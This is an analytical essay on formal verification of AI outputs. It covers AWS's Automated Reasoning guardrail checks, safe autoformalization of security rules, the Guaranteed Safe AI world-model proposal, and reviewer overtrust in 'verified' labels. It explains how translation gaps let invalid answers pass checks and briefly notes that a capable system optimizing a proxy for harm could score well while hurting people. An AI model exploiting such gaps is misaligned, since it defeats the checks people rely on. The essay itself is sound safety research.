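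Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with rules from a policy document. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes two translations by language models. When a customer uploads the document, the models extract variables and logical rules from it, which the customer can review and test. Later, when the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into values for those variables. A program then uses formal logic to determine whether the answer agrees with the rules. The service reports its findings but does not block anything, so the customer's software has to decide how to act on them.

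AWS gives an example of how a valid result can mislead. Someone says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." Suppose the policy contains one rule:

`has_doctors_note → may_submit_late`

The translation sets `has_doctors_note` to true, the permission follows, and the result is "valid". The policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, so the translation drops the word "fake" before the formal check begins. Adding such a variable would help with this sentence, but not with a student who says only "I have a doctor's note", because the service has no access to the note.

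AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who built the service, report soundness above 99% in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They use "soundness" more loosely than it is used for a proof checker, which is either sound or not. Their percentage measures how often the whole system, including its translations, avoided a false acceptance on particular tests. The rate may differ on other documents, and AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

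The AWS service reduces translation errors by translating each text several times and using formal logic to check whether the versions are equivalent. Its *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* also lists a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each translation, and customers can set the threshold. Repeated translation, like a vote among models, misses mistakes that all the versions share. If the policy has no variable for a fake note, every version will leave the note out and the check will find them equivalent.

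Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, also from AWS, try to make the translation itself safer. Their method relies on the fact that a specification can safely be stricter than the rule it enforces. Take the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model might propose these formal versions, from strictest to weakest:

- Every request has a security certificate and a signed token for payments.
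- Every request has a security certificate.
- Every request has some valid credential, such as a password-like key.

A solver orders the versions by strictness. The search starts from a strict version that a language model judges sufficient, then considers the weaker ones step by step. At each step, the model only has to judge whether the extra cases the weaker version allows still satisfy the rule. In the first step, these are requests with a certificate but no payment token. If the service must follow card-industry standards that require proof of authorization for payments, the model should reject these cases, and the search keeps the strictest version.

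Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the chosen formula is safe to enforce if the model never gives a wrong "yes". A wrong "yes" can let a violation through, while a wrong "no" only leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

Experts judged that the formulas this method chose for 20 security rules were all safe. A majority vote among the candidates chose an unsafe formula in 25% of the cases. The same model without the step-by-step search also did so in 25%, and rejected every candidate in another 30%. With only 20 cases, a true failure rate as high as 14% would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty. On 152 further rules, Acar and Goldweber inspected the choices that another language model had flagged and confirmed three unsafe ones, and there may be more among the choices that nobody inspected. So the model sometimes gives a wrong "yes", at a rate that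 can't be derived from the theorem.

*Position* (2026), which argues for combining language models with symbolic checkers, distinguishes translating prose for a sound checker from letting a learned judge decide. According to the paper, translation widens the range of tasks that a sound checker can handle, while a learned judge makes soundness probabilistic. That is right about the last step, but in Safe, EG-VAR and Amazon's service, a learned model can determine which formal statement the checker receives, so any guarantee about the original prose is probabilistic too.

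### A world model and a definition of harm

A more ambitious proposal would supply the missing facts and the missing property together. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
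- A *verifier* proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the agent that proposes to delete a folder, the world model would have to cover who uses the files and whether copies exist, and the specification would have to define which losses are acceptable. The verifier would then approve or refuse the command, and the agent could remain as opaque as today's language models.

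Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, though engineers also relied on safety margins and experience to reduce failures.

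One objection that they discuss is that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps of a system's operation, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The calculation is sound, but long tasks need an extremely accurate model, and somebody has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

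One proposal for handling human behaviour is for the model to allow a set of possible actions for each person and for the verifier to establish safety for every action in the set. This avoids having to predict what people will do. However, a larger set makes it harder to prove anything safe, so the system would probably refuse more useful actions.

They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply seems weaker, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions about only one course of action, while a guarantee has to cover every way an action could cause harm. The AI's predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can inspect. More convincingly, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets regulators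 and other outsiders dispute those assumptions.

The other main objection is that harm is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the term is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed account of what happens to people who follow its advice. Simpler measures can stand in for harm in ordinary circumstances. But just as a generator can learn to exploit a checker, a capable system that optimizes such a measure may find actions that score well and still hurt people, with much higher stakes.

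They answer in part that other approaches also need a definition of good behaviour, at least for training. They add that AI can help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two of them conflict. A specification may also be stricter than necessary, as with the security rules of Acar and Goldweber. They also point to narrow goals that need no general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is a formal property, and the machine receives the requested sequence as input. However, a dangerous sequence missing from the list would still pass.

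The difficulty varies across their longer list of applications. Translating code between programming languages needs only a model of the program's inputs and of possible attackers. A diagnosis agent, by their account, needs a world model of the human body and a specification that the agent diagnoses diseases precisely, but listing these requirements does little to help anyone build the checker. For systems in use, they recommend monitoring whether the world model's predictions come true and having a safe fallback if they don't, since one can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

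Since 2024, the clearest progress has been on the verifier. Agents that can prove most small programs correct, or formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, can do much of the expert labour that Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to automate. The work on translating security rules is a modest advance on specifications, because those rules are about computers and already have a fairly precise meaning. Neither advance tests whether anyone can build an adequate model of patients, users or an economy, and a stronger verifier doesn't make a poor world model more accurate.

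### Checking the formal core

A practical alternative is to check the part of a task that meets the three conditions and leave the rest to people. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) does this for programs in languages that have no good verifier. Agents translate the program, its libraries' documentation and the developer's intent into a language that has one, and prove the result there. Because nobody has formally proved that all the translations are correct, the paper calls this "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification. Users can review the translated specifications and correct misunderstandings.

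That review only helps if people can understand it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied administrators' rules for who may access which files in a cloud system. Their tool uses the formal rules to describe exactly which requests are allowed, and a language model simplifies that description. Another program counts matching requests to measure how closely the simplified version fits the exact one. If the fit is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact version instead. In a user study, the tool raised the accuracy of people reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

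Here the language model works in the opposite direction from the translators in Safe and EG-VAR. It starts from something formal, so a program can measure how much the simplification changes the original. The administrator still has to decide whether the right requests are allowed.

The hospital could divide the work in a similar way:

| Part of the order | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Drug code, unit, dose limit and listed interactions | The program |
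| The child's weight and other current medicines | A nurse, with the child and the parents |
| Whether the child needs paracetamol | A clinician |

The program can help the nurse by displaying the facts it relied on. Someone standing beside a small six-year-old might notice the mistake if the program displays "600 mg is within the limit for a child of 44 kg", but not if it displays only "verified". Amazon's service can provide similar information, since its explanations include the rules and variable values behind a result. A reader who sees `has_doctors_note = true` can at least ask to see the note.

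A "verified" label might lead people to trust the unchecked parts too much. The nurse may assume that somebody has already confirmed the weight. The label might also have the opposite effect if the nurse no longer has to recalculate doses and has more time to examine the child. The accuracy figures for these systems can't settle this because they don't measure how people use them. The study by Vatsa and colleagues tested whether a clearer description helped people review a policy, not whether a label makes them careless.

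An experiment could test this risk directly by giving nurses the same faulty orders with no label, with the word "verified", or with the sentence about 44 kg, and counting how many wrong weights they catch. Without such results, the risk is plausible but its size is unknown. Developers' wording gives some grounds for concern, because a customer who reads only the advertisement, or a reader who sees only the label, would not learn the limits of the check. AWS advertises "provable assurance" in detecting false statements by AI, while its documentation limits a valid result to what the policy's variables capture. Ren presents EG-VAR as a path toward eliminating hallucination, although a mistranslated question can still receive a verified answer.
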